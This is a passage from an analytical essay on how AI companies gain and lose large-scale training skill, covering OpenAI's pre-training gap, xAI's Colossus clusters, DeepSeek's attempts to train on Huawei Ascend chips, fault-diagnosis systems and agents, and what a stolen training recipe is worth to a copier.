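Even forgetting at Lockheed's rate might cost an AI company less than people assume. If each doubling of experience cuts costs by 20%, losing half of that experience raises them by 25%. On Benkard's steeper curve, they rise by 55%. Either increase would be expensive on a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the company would still have an advantage over a beginner.

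### Knowledge in engineers and in the plant

Companies can do something about these losses. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that chip makers improved through deliberate efforts to reduce faults and costs, not automatically as they made more chips. They also found that some of what engineers learn while developing a new process applies only where they developed it, and is lost when the company transfers the process elsewhere.

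Both findings have close parallels in AI training. OpenAI's engineers learned about torch.sum because they insisted on investigating a rare crash instead of just restarting the job. AI companies also develop their methods on small runs before transferring them to a large cluster, where some settings no longer work. This second parallel is weaker because a chip maker can install the same equipment in its development laboratory and its factory, but an AI company can't build a small cluster that has all the problems of a large one.

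Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, studied a car plant that added a second shift after the first had already learned to avoid many defects. The new workers started with a defect rate near the level the first shift had reached by then. Most of what the plant had learned was evidently in its equipment, procedures and system for recording and fixing defects, rather than in the first shift's own knowledge and skill.

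The second shift built the same cars on the same line, so the study shows that knowledge can survive a change of people when the product and machines stay the same. An AI company that keeps a searchable log of failures, as Reflection AI did for Beam, and turns its fixes into software should similarly be able to replace many of its engineers without losing its skill. But AI companies more often move many of the same people to a new cluster and a new model. The DRAM results, which are much less encouraging, are a better guide to that situation.

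### OpenAI from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI is the best test case for these ideas because it completed a very large run, GPT-4.5, and then stepped back from runs of that size for about a year.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. That November, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7*, a SemiAnalysis article, that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pre-training run for a new, broadly deployed frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. They took this as a sign of how hard such runs are, and contrasted OpenAI with Google, which had just trained Gemini 3 entirely on its own chips.

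The claim has so many conditions that it is easy to misread. OpenAI completed and released GPT-4.5, but its price kept most people from using it. GPT-5 was widely used, but OpenAI had not attempted a full-scale pre-training run for it. The claim could be true of a company that tried and failed, or of one that decided to spend its money on something else. The article is mainly about the merits of Google's chips and cites no source for its statement about OpenAI.

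The Information's *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google's Pretraining Prowess*, published after Gemini 3 came out, also described pre-training as an area where OpenAI had recently struggled. It reported that Sam Altman had told researchers to expect "rough vibes". Google's success was awkward for OpenAI because it came largely from better pre-training, which OpenAI had been focusing on less.

A few days after Gemini 3's release, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told Core Memory in *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that OpenAI had spent the past half-year "supercharging" its pre-training and "building that muscle". He said it had put together a strong team and made sure that someone was working on every important part of the problem. He added that OpenAI already had internal models as good as Gemini 3 and could easily compete with Google on pre-training.

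Chen's remark about building muscle does not prove that OpenAI had lost any skill, because people also build muscle to become stronger than they ever were. The dates are more informative. Half a year before the interview was about June 2025, two months before GPT-5 came out, so OpenAI returned to pre-training before it had seen Gemini 3 or even the reception of GPT-5. Chen also described the work in terms of people and attention, which suggests that pre-training had been short of both. Chen, who was responsible for OpenAI's research and was speaking just after a rival's success, had good reason to sound confident about the results.

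GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was the next test of that confidence. Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026), in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, also for SemiAnalysis, called it OpenAI's first increase in the scale of pre-training since "the failed GPT-4.5". They said another OpenAI project, codenamed Garlic, didn't count, but didn't explain why. They had tested GPT-5.5 before its release and judged it the best model at some tasks, whereas OpenAI's coding models had lagged behind Anthropic's for about six months. OpenAI charged developers a fifteenth of GPT-4.5's price for input tokens ($5 per million) and a fifth for output tokens ($30 per million).

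OpenAI and Nvidia said they had trained GPT-5.5 on a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Kan and colleagues say, without giving a source, that this was true only of the reinforcement learning stage and that pre-training never reached that scale. The distinction matters because reinforcement learning can use loosely connected groups of chips, many of which do little except generate answers for the model to learn from. Running it on 100,000 chips takes skill, but does not prove that a company can keep 100,000 chips synchronized for weeks of pre-training.

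GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. Brockman described it as OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, but this does not settle the argument about GPT-5.5, because a run on exactly 100,000 chips, or slightly fewer, would be consistent with both statements. Brockman also did not say which stage of Astra's training used the chips. When Stratechery asked whether Astra was based on a new pre-training run, he said that OpenAI was not discussing such details. OpenAI's largest pre-training job may therefore still be well below 100,000 GPUs, though Brockman's emphasis on the engineering challenge makes a large one more likely.

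### Forgetting, departures or a change of plan

OpenAI's move away from very large runs after GPT-4.5 could mean that it had lost some of its ability to do them, or that it had found a better use for its chips.

For GPT-5, the second explanation is well supported. According to Epoch AI, until 2024 companies typically spent about 100 times as much on computing for pre-training as for all later training, for example $200 million and $2 million. The reasoning methods that appeared in September 2024 made tripling the later training at least as useful as tripling the pre-training, and in this example it would cost an extra $4 million instead of an extra $400 million. Epoch AI also estimates that these methods let a company match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. These figures are rough and based on limited data, and the size of the gain depends on the test, but even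 if they are wrong by a factor of ten, expanding the later training is clearly the better choice.

Chen told Core Memory that OpenAI had bet on reasoning more than two years earlier, when the idea was unpopular because pre-training was still working so well. Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* reports that Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, expected reasoning to define 2025. McGrew still counted large-scale pre-training as one of the three foundations of advanced AI, so this was a change in what to work on next rather than a rejection of pre-training.

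Epoch AI cites an estimate that companies could increase the training they do after pre-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1% of the cost of pre-training would match that cost in eight months, and tripling it would no longer be cheap. For this reason, Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published Astra's total, but a first run on more than 100,000 GPUs fits the prediction.

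Departures explain less. Senior staff left OpenAI in 2024, but this did not stop its largest run to date, GPT-4.5, most or all of which it trained that year. Meta recruited heavily from OpenAI in 2025, but Chen said that before Meta hired anyone, it had approached half of Chen's direct reports and all of them had turned it down. This is weak evidence, because a research chief is unlikely to admit to having lost essential people. Nobody has published a list of who left the pre-training team, but the best-known departures tend to involve people who did other work. For instance, Jerry Tworek, who left in January 2026, had worked on reasoning models, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026). By then OpenAI had already been rebuilding its pre-training for half a year.

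Forgetting is harder to rule out, partly because it can follow from a sensible change of plan. If a company moves its best engineers and most of its chips to reinforcement learning, the people left on pre-training get less practice, and some of their tools fall behind the hardware. Lockheed's managers also had good reasons to cut production when orders fell, but the company lost skills it later needed.

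Unlike Lockheed's production lines, OpenAI was never idle. Epoch AI estimates that its spending on computing for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and Chen said that more of its computing went to exploratory research than to training the models it released. Its engineers were therefore still training models and running clusters every day. As far as outsiders can tell, they much less often ran a single synchronous job across most of the company's chips, so whatever skill OpenAI lost was probably mostly in running jobs of that size.

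The best evidence that OpenAI did not forget much is how quickly it recovered. It released GPT-5.5 about ten months after starting the pre-training effort that Chen described, and Astra followed five months later. OpenAI had needed almost two years to get from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The comparison is not exact, since GPT-4.5 aimed for a tenfold increase in computing and the later increases are unknown. Still, if OpenAI had lost most of what it learned from GPT-4.5, it should have taken longer to return to large runs.

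The main explanation is therefore a change of plan, which probably also left engineers somewhat out of practice. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how often the pre-training runs for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 were interrupted and how quickly its engineers restarted them. If the later run had more problems per GPU early on, on similar hardware, lost skill would be the most likely cause.

### How rare the large jumps are

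The gap in OpenAI's record looks less unusual beside other companies' records. According to Epoch AI, most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The compute used for the very largest runs was growing about fivefold a year, a rate that would multiply it by more than 50 over the same period. The largest runs often did not produce the best models. Behemoth, for example, was among the largest models of its time but did not clearly beat its rivals.

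Anthropic's more recent figures are consistent with this. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that outside estimates of their training compute had usually been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute to recent gains in model capabilities.

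Most of Anthropic's 2026 models therefore needed less than twice the estimated computation for Behemoth, and less than three times that for the largest Llama 3 model, which Meta released in 2024. Not every new flagship model involved a large increase in scale, although some outsiders assumed so.

If successive runs are of similar size, most of what engineers learn from one still applies to the next, provided that the chips and the design do not change too much. A company that releases several such models a year also has less time to forget what it learned. It is more like a manufacturer with steady orders than like Lockheed in the 1970s.

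But it also gets very little practice at making large jumps. Suppose that a company makes one every two years and forgets at Lockheed's rate, so that 38% of its experience survives from one jump to the next. Just after a jump, its experience is

1 + 0.38 + 0.38² + … = 1.6 jumps

and it can never have more than that, however long it stays in business. With a jump every year, the limit is 2.6. The real rate of forgetting may well be lower for AI companies, but even with no forgetting at all, a company that makes a jump every two years needs a decade to collect five. Kaplan's "most" also leaves room for a few much larger Claude models, and those would be the ones from which Anthropic learned how to handle a jump. For everyone else, rehearsals such as OpenAI's de-risking runs and Meta's simulation of 100,000 GPUs probably provide more of the relevant practice than the jumps themselves.

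## Newcomers and copiers at a new scale

Even the oldest AI companies have made only a few large jumps in scale, and some of what they learned from each was out of date by the next. A newcomer may therefore have less to learn than the leaders' long records suggest. How much this helps depends on which knowledge goes out of date and how much of the rest a newcomer can gain by copying others or hiring experienced people.

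### Why a jump could help followers

In the earlier example, a leader with 63 units of experience has 0.26 of a beginner's cost. If only a tenth of that experience still counts after a jump in scale, the leader's cost rises to 0.53 of the beginner's. Its relative advantage halves even though the beginner has learned nothing.

The absolute gap can grow even as the ratio shrinks. If a beginner has four times as many problems on the larger run, 100 problems at the old scale become 400. The leader goes from 26 problems to about 212, so the difference rises from 74 to about 188. A newcomer with limited money may care more about that difference than about the ratio.

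Leaders can also reply that their most useful knowledge, such as Meta's and OpenAI's methods of diagnosing faults, lasts longest. Their staff have also been through a large run and routinely rehearse before the next one. A newcomer has to build all this while dealing with the new scale.

### What a copier gets

A recipe is the written knowledge a company would use to repeat a training run. It covers the model's design, the data mixture, the learning rate and other settings, how the model is divided among the chips, and often the code. A copier may take it from a published report or steal it.

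If the copier wants to repeat a run that the leader has already completed on similar machines, it can find most of what it needs in the recipe. It knows that the run can succeed, and it can compare its own loss curve with a healthy one. It also benefits from fixes that it doesn't understand. For example, a copy of OpenAI's software would include the corrected torch.sum line, so the copier would never need to discover the bug. The estimate that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4 was for a similar situation, though with OpenAI's own staff and tools.

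A lab training at the frontier can only start from the settings of a smaller run, and nobody has a healthy loss curve at the new scale for comparison. For example, any lab can copy DeepSeek's cap of 10 on extreme values, but DeepSeek can't fully explain the cap, so a lab training a larger model can't know whether 10 is still right.

Recipes seldom explain how to find an unfamiliar fault. They record the result of an investigation but usually leave out the signs that made engineers suspicious, the wrong guesses, and the order in which those guesses were ruled out. Meta's OPT-175B logbook and Marin's public records are exceptions, but even they describe faults that engineers have already seen.

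The learning curve shows how much this omission could matter. Irwin and Klenow found that a memory-chip maker learned about a third as much from a rival's production as from its own. Suppose a copier gets a third of the leader's 63 units, or 21. The table gives each company's cost as a fraction of a beginner's at the same scale.

| Situation | Copier | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Scale the leader has mastered | 0.37 | 0.26 |
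| New scale, a tenth of all experience still counts | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| New scale, only experience outside the recipe still counts (15% of it) | 1.00 | 0.53 |

In the last row, the leader is as well off as in the row above, because 15% of the 42 units it kept to itself equals 10% of 63, but the copier gets no help. Real recipes are unlikely to become worthless, since rules for setting the learning rate and many design choices carry over. But measuring how much experience a leader keeps after a jump does not show how much a copier keeps.

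### xAI's fast start

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, came close to being the newcomer that would test these arguments. It turned a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus, now Colossus 1. Nvidia, which supplied the chips and helped build the site, said that construction took 122 days and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Colossus had 100,000 GPUs at that stage, and xAI was already doubling the number. By February 2025, xAI had trained its Grok 3 model there, as Buntz (2025) described in *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI ‘Colossus’*.

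OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in the same month, after training it on at most 100,000 GPUs. xAI was less than two years old, so it clearly did not need a decade of experience to complete a run that may have been of similar size. xAI has not said how many of its GPUs worked on a single job or how often the job stopped, so it is unclear which company's run went more smoothly.

xAI did have others' experience to draw on, though. Its founding team included people who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Nvidia's engineers helped with the installation. xAI also started with the H100, whose early faults Meta and other customers had already run into, whereas OpenAI's engineers had to deal with new hardware for GPT-4.5.

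xAI's skill at construction carried over to its next site, Colossus 2. The company bought a warehouse for it on 7 March 2025. By 22 August, SemiAnalysis counted enough cooling equipment there for about 110,000 GB200 chips, and calculated that xAI had done in six months what had taken Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. Putting up a building quickly is a different skill from training a model in it, however, and the next stage of xAI's expansion went less well.

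### The trouble at Colossus 1

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, later acquired xAI. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that SpaceX could not get Colossus 1 to work well with its other data centres. SpaceX had planned to train advanced models on three connected campuses, according to a summary by Asianet Newsable. But data took too long to travel between Colossus 1 and the other two, which were more than ten miles away. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) adds that ageing network equipment and a mix of chip generations made the problem worse.

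Distance alone should not have been decisive. Light takes about 0.08 milliseconds to travel ten miles through optical fibre. That delay is negligible if the sites exchange data once per training step, but 10,000 consecutive exchanges would add 0.8 seconds, a significant delay when a step takes only a few seconds. Engineers therefore have to divide the work so that little of it depends on the long links, and give those links enough capacity for the data they still carry. Meta did something similar when it spread 12 replicas over four buildings, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster. Experienced developers had therefore faced this problem before, though neither company has published enough to show whether its method would have worked at Memphis.

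The mixed chips are also a weaker explanation than some reports suggest. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, an article from Tom's Hardware, cites the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities' estimate of about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but does arithmetic at the same speed. A GB200 does about 2.4 times as much work, so in synchronous training the GB200s finish early and wait for the rest. If every chip gets an equal share of the work, the cluster performs like 220,000 H100s instead of a possible 248,000, a loss of about a ninth. Engineers could reduce the loss by giving the GB200s more work or using them for something else. Maintaining fast, stable software for several kinds of chip is probably a bigger burden, but it is hard to quantify.

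Tom's Hardware also blames the mixture for a reported "model FLOPs utilization" of only 11%. This is the share of the chips' theoretical maximum arithmetic that goes into a model. The figure comes from an internal memo and, according to The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, covers xAI's whole stock of around 500,000 GPUs rather than Colossus 1 alone. Utilization across a whole company also drops when researchers leave chips idle while they study their results.

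A researcher at a rival company called 11% "appallingly low", but also said that most of xAI's competitors had trouble getting past 40%. Even a single run by an experienced company can fall well short of that. Behemoth's 390 trillion operations a second were only about 20% of an H100's theoretical maximum in FP8. xAI was probably using its chips poorly, but the memo doesn't show that mixed hardware was the reason.

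SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026. xAI had trained Grok 3 there, so some headlines were wrong to say that the site could not train Grok. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites, and SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the capital cost of the older site at $12.9 billion, which is less than a year of those payments. With a newer site available, SpaceX would have had a good commercial reason to accept the deal even if Colossus 1 had worked perfectly.

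xAI had also lost many of its people. By March 2026, nine of its 11 co-founders other than Musk had left, Fortune (2026) reported, and Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around". A young company has had less time to turn what its engineers know into software and procedures, so it probably loses more when they go. Nobody has shown that the departures caused the trouble at Colossus 1, and some of the people who left may not have worked on infrastructure at all.

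xAI reached the largest scale of the day very quickly on one site, with well-understood chips and its supplier's help. It then had trouble with a task for which Nvidia's standard design was less of a guide. That fits the leaders' reply, although Meta's hard start at Prometheus is a reminder that experienced companies also struggle when they leave the standard design behind.

### DeepSeek's recipe on other chips

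DeepSeek avoided many of the problems of huge clusters by making better use of a small one. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost, as Goldman (2025) noted in *China’s DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which it said it had trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. If those chips were as reliable as the ones used to train Llama 3, the job would have stopped about once a day, compared with every three hours for Llama 3.

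DeepSeek had more chips than that in total. TechNode (2025) summarises a report in The Information that DeepSeek used 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100 and H800, for R1. The two figures are compatible if 50,000 covers the company's whole stock, including chips for experiments and for running finished models. DeepSeek therefore had few chips only compared with the largest American companies.

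After R1's release, Chinese regulators encouraged DeepSeek to replace its Nvidia chips with Huawei's Ascend processors. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend processors and run into persistent technical problems. DeepSeek could not complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference (running the finished model). Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) gives the same account, but it appeared at the same time and is probably not independent.

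The failed run may not have been the only reason for the delay. Two months earlier, TechNode's summary had mentioned a shortage of Nvidia's H20 chips and the DeepSeek chief executive's dissatisfaction with R2's performance. The public accounts don't specify what went wrong on the Ascend chips or how many DeepSeek used.

If the Financial Times report is right, DeepSeek's failed run on Ascend chips is the clearest available test of how well a recipe transfers to unfamiliar hardware. A copier usually lacks both the original staff and the original cluster, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more. DeepSeek had written the recipe and still employed people who understood it, but when it changed the chips, even the manufacturer's engineers could not get the run to work. Another company with a stolen copy of the recipe and the same chips would presumably have done no better.

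### Ascend since 2025

DeepSeek and Huawei have made progress since then, mostly on tasks that are easier than pre-training. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Huawei said its chips had handled part of the training of Flash, the smaller version (Baptista, Reuters). But ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) says DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips, and a US official had said the same before the release, according to the DeepLearning.AI news summary *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*. Both accounts could be true if Nvidia chips handled most of the training and Huawei's Ascend chips handled a smaller part, but Huawei did not say which part.

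In June a team led by Huawei announced that it had further trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter version of V4 on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, attributes the details to the Shenzhen government, which said that the training adjusted all the model's parameters. This is harder than inference, and the model was very large. But the team started from a model that already worked, and 1,000 chips is a small cluster. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, still described Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training.

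The next test will be V5, which DeepSeek plans to train on Ascend chips, according to a Chinese press report summarised in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the newer Ascend 950 as the main training chip. As of early December 2026, DeepSeek had not announced a complete pre-training run on Ascend. A success would show that DeepSeek had learned to use the new chips, though Huawei's improvements to the chips and their software would also have contributed.

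### Open reports, shared software and hired staff

DeepSeek has also made relearning easier for its rivals. It released V4 with a detailed technical report and updated versions of three software libraries: DeepEP, which moves data between experts; DeepGEMM, which multiplies matrices; and FlashMLA, which speeds up attention. Laboratories around the world use these libraries, according to Kan and colleagues. A newcomer that adopts them does not have to spend months making its own code as fast.

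The code helps only labs with the hardware it supports. DeepSeek said that a new program in DeepGEMM supported both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips, but Kan and colleagues found that the public code covered only Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations. In December 2026 DeepSeek did publish the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). That will help other companies run models on Huawei's chips, but training also needs code to calculate gradients, run the optimizer and recover from failures.

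Companies have started to publish their diagnostic methods too, which weakens the argument that only leaders know how to find faults. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese company Tencent had used for more than six months on a cluster of over 10,000 GPUs. The paper compares it with nine earlier published systems, including ByteDance's MegaScale and ByteRobust.

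ARGUS detects parts that slow down without failing. In one job on 4,096 GPUs, such slowdowns wasted about 23,758 GPU-hours, or 7% of the job's computing. The system records what the CPUs are doing, how long each phase of a training step takes, and how long each small GPU program runs. It compares these times across the cluster to narrow tens of thousands of GPUs down to fewer than ten suspects. To limit the data, ARGUS summarises about 10 megabytes per GPU per step in 2.7 kilobytes. The monitoring slows training by less than 2%.

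A newcomer can learn a lot from such a paper, including which measurements to collect before its first large run. But ARGUS uses Nvidia's tools to time the GPU programs, so a company with Ascend chips could copy the idea but would have to rebuild that part. It would also have to learn what times are normal on its own cluster.

Hired staff can supply some of what a paper leaves out. An engineer who has seen many loss curves can judge an unfamiliar one and knows which explanations to try first. xAI's founders brought this kind of experience, as did the people Meta hired from OpenAI. But they can't bring the old cluster or the software their former colleagues maintained, and some of what they know may be useful only at their old lab, as Hatch and Mowery found with chip makers.

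### AI agents as debuggers

Some preliminary published evidence suggests that AI agents shorten the debugging of training runs. Zhou and colleagues report that, in their early experience, agents using data from their ARGUS system cut the time to diagnose a fault from tens of minutes to minutes, though engineers still have to confirm the root cause. The figure comes from the system's own developers, and faults differ greatly in difficulty, so it is not a reliable guide to bugs that take weeks to find.

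*Plumbline* (2026) describes how an agent can work on harder problems. The agent reads the records that every GPU's process left and forms a hypothesis about the cause. It then looks for the smallest test that could disprove the hypothesis, such as running one operation on an ordinary processor, and narrows the search from the whole run to a single line of code. This used to be expensive because engineers often had to repeat the job at full size to test each idea. The agent reruns the failed job only to confirm the cause or the repair. Each diagnosis ends with a new automatic check for the same fault, and a human reviewer takes over when the agent has no hypothesis left that one job could test.

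*SIGMA*, the paper on early-life hardware, applies agents to chips whose faults nobody understands well yet. In synchronous training, healthy servers produce similar measurements, so the agents look for a server whose measurements differ. They remove it and check whether the job recovers. If it doesn't, they use the result to choose the next suspect. Other agents write new detection rules as code, debug them and review their logic.

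This method doesn't depend on anyone having seen the fault before, so it is promising for new chips and larger clusters. It would be much less useful against a software bug that affects every server, because no server would stand out. The torch.sum bug was in code that OpenAI's whole cluster shared, so an agent would have needed to read the code, as the agent in *Plumbline* does.

It is unclear whether agents will help newcomers more than leaders. If a general-purpose model can diagnose faults from the current run's records alone, any company can buy part of the skill that used to come from experience. If agents work much better when they can search records of years of past failures, leaders will gain more because they have those records. Leaders may also have stronger models that they haven't released. The most helpful experiment would compare agents with and without access to records of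 past failures, but the published results don't include this comparison.

### What a stolen recipe is worth

A stolen training recipe is more useful if the thief's cluster closely resembles the one the developers used. A plan that divides a model among 64 GPUs in one NVLink group is of little use on servers where only eight GPUs have fast connections. Code for Nvidia's chips has to be rewritten to run on Ascend, and Meta could not have used a list of common H100 faults to predict what would go wrong with Blackwell. But a rival with the same racks could use the plan, the code and the fault list immediately.

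Some secrets are valuable on any cluster. If Meta did use expert-choice routing for Behemoth, a one-sentence warning that it leaks information about future tokens could have saved the company much of the trouble, whatever its chips. The discovery that reasoning training worked was also useful to everyone. A person can remember findings this short, so protecting them is different from securing a large codebase. If a company's most likely copier has different chips, the company should worry more about leaking these findings than about leaking its configuration files.

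Scale gives a leading lab only partial protection from copiers. A recipe for last year's model may be little help with next year's, which helps the leader stay ahead at the frontier, but it can still let a rival reproduce last year's model. If the leader is worried about misuse of a model it already has, a copier does not need to reach a new scale to do harm.

A stolen recipe that was useless to a copier can become useful if the copier later buys or rents chips like the leader's. Export restrictions make this harder for Chinese companies, but they also give them a reason to develop recipes for Huawei's Ascend chips. If DeepSeek completes V5 on Ascend and publishes its methods as openly as before, other companies with Ascend clusters will have a recipe written for machines like theirs.
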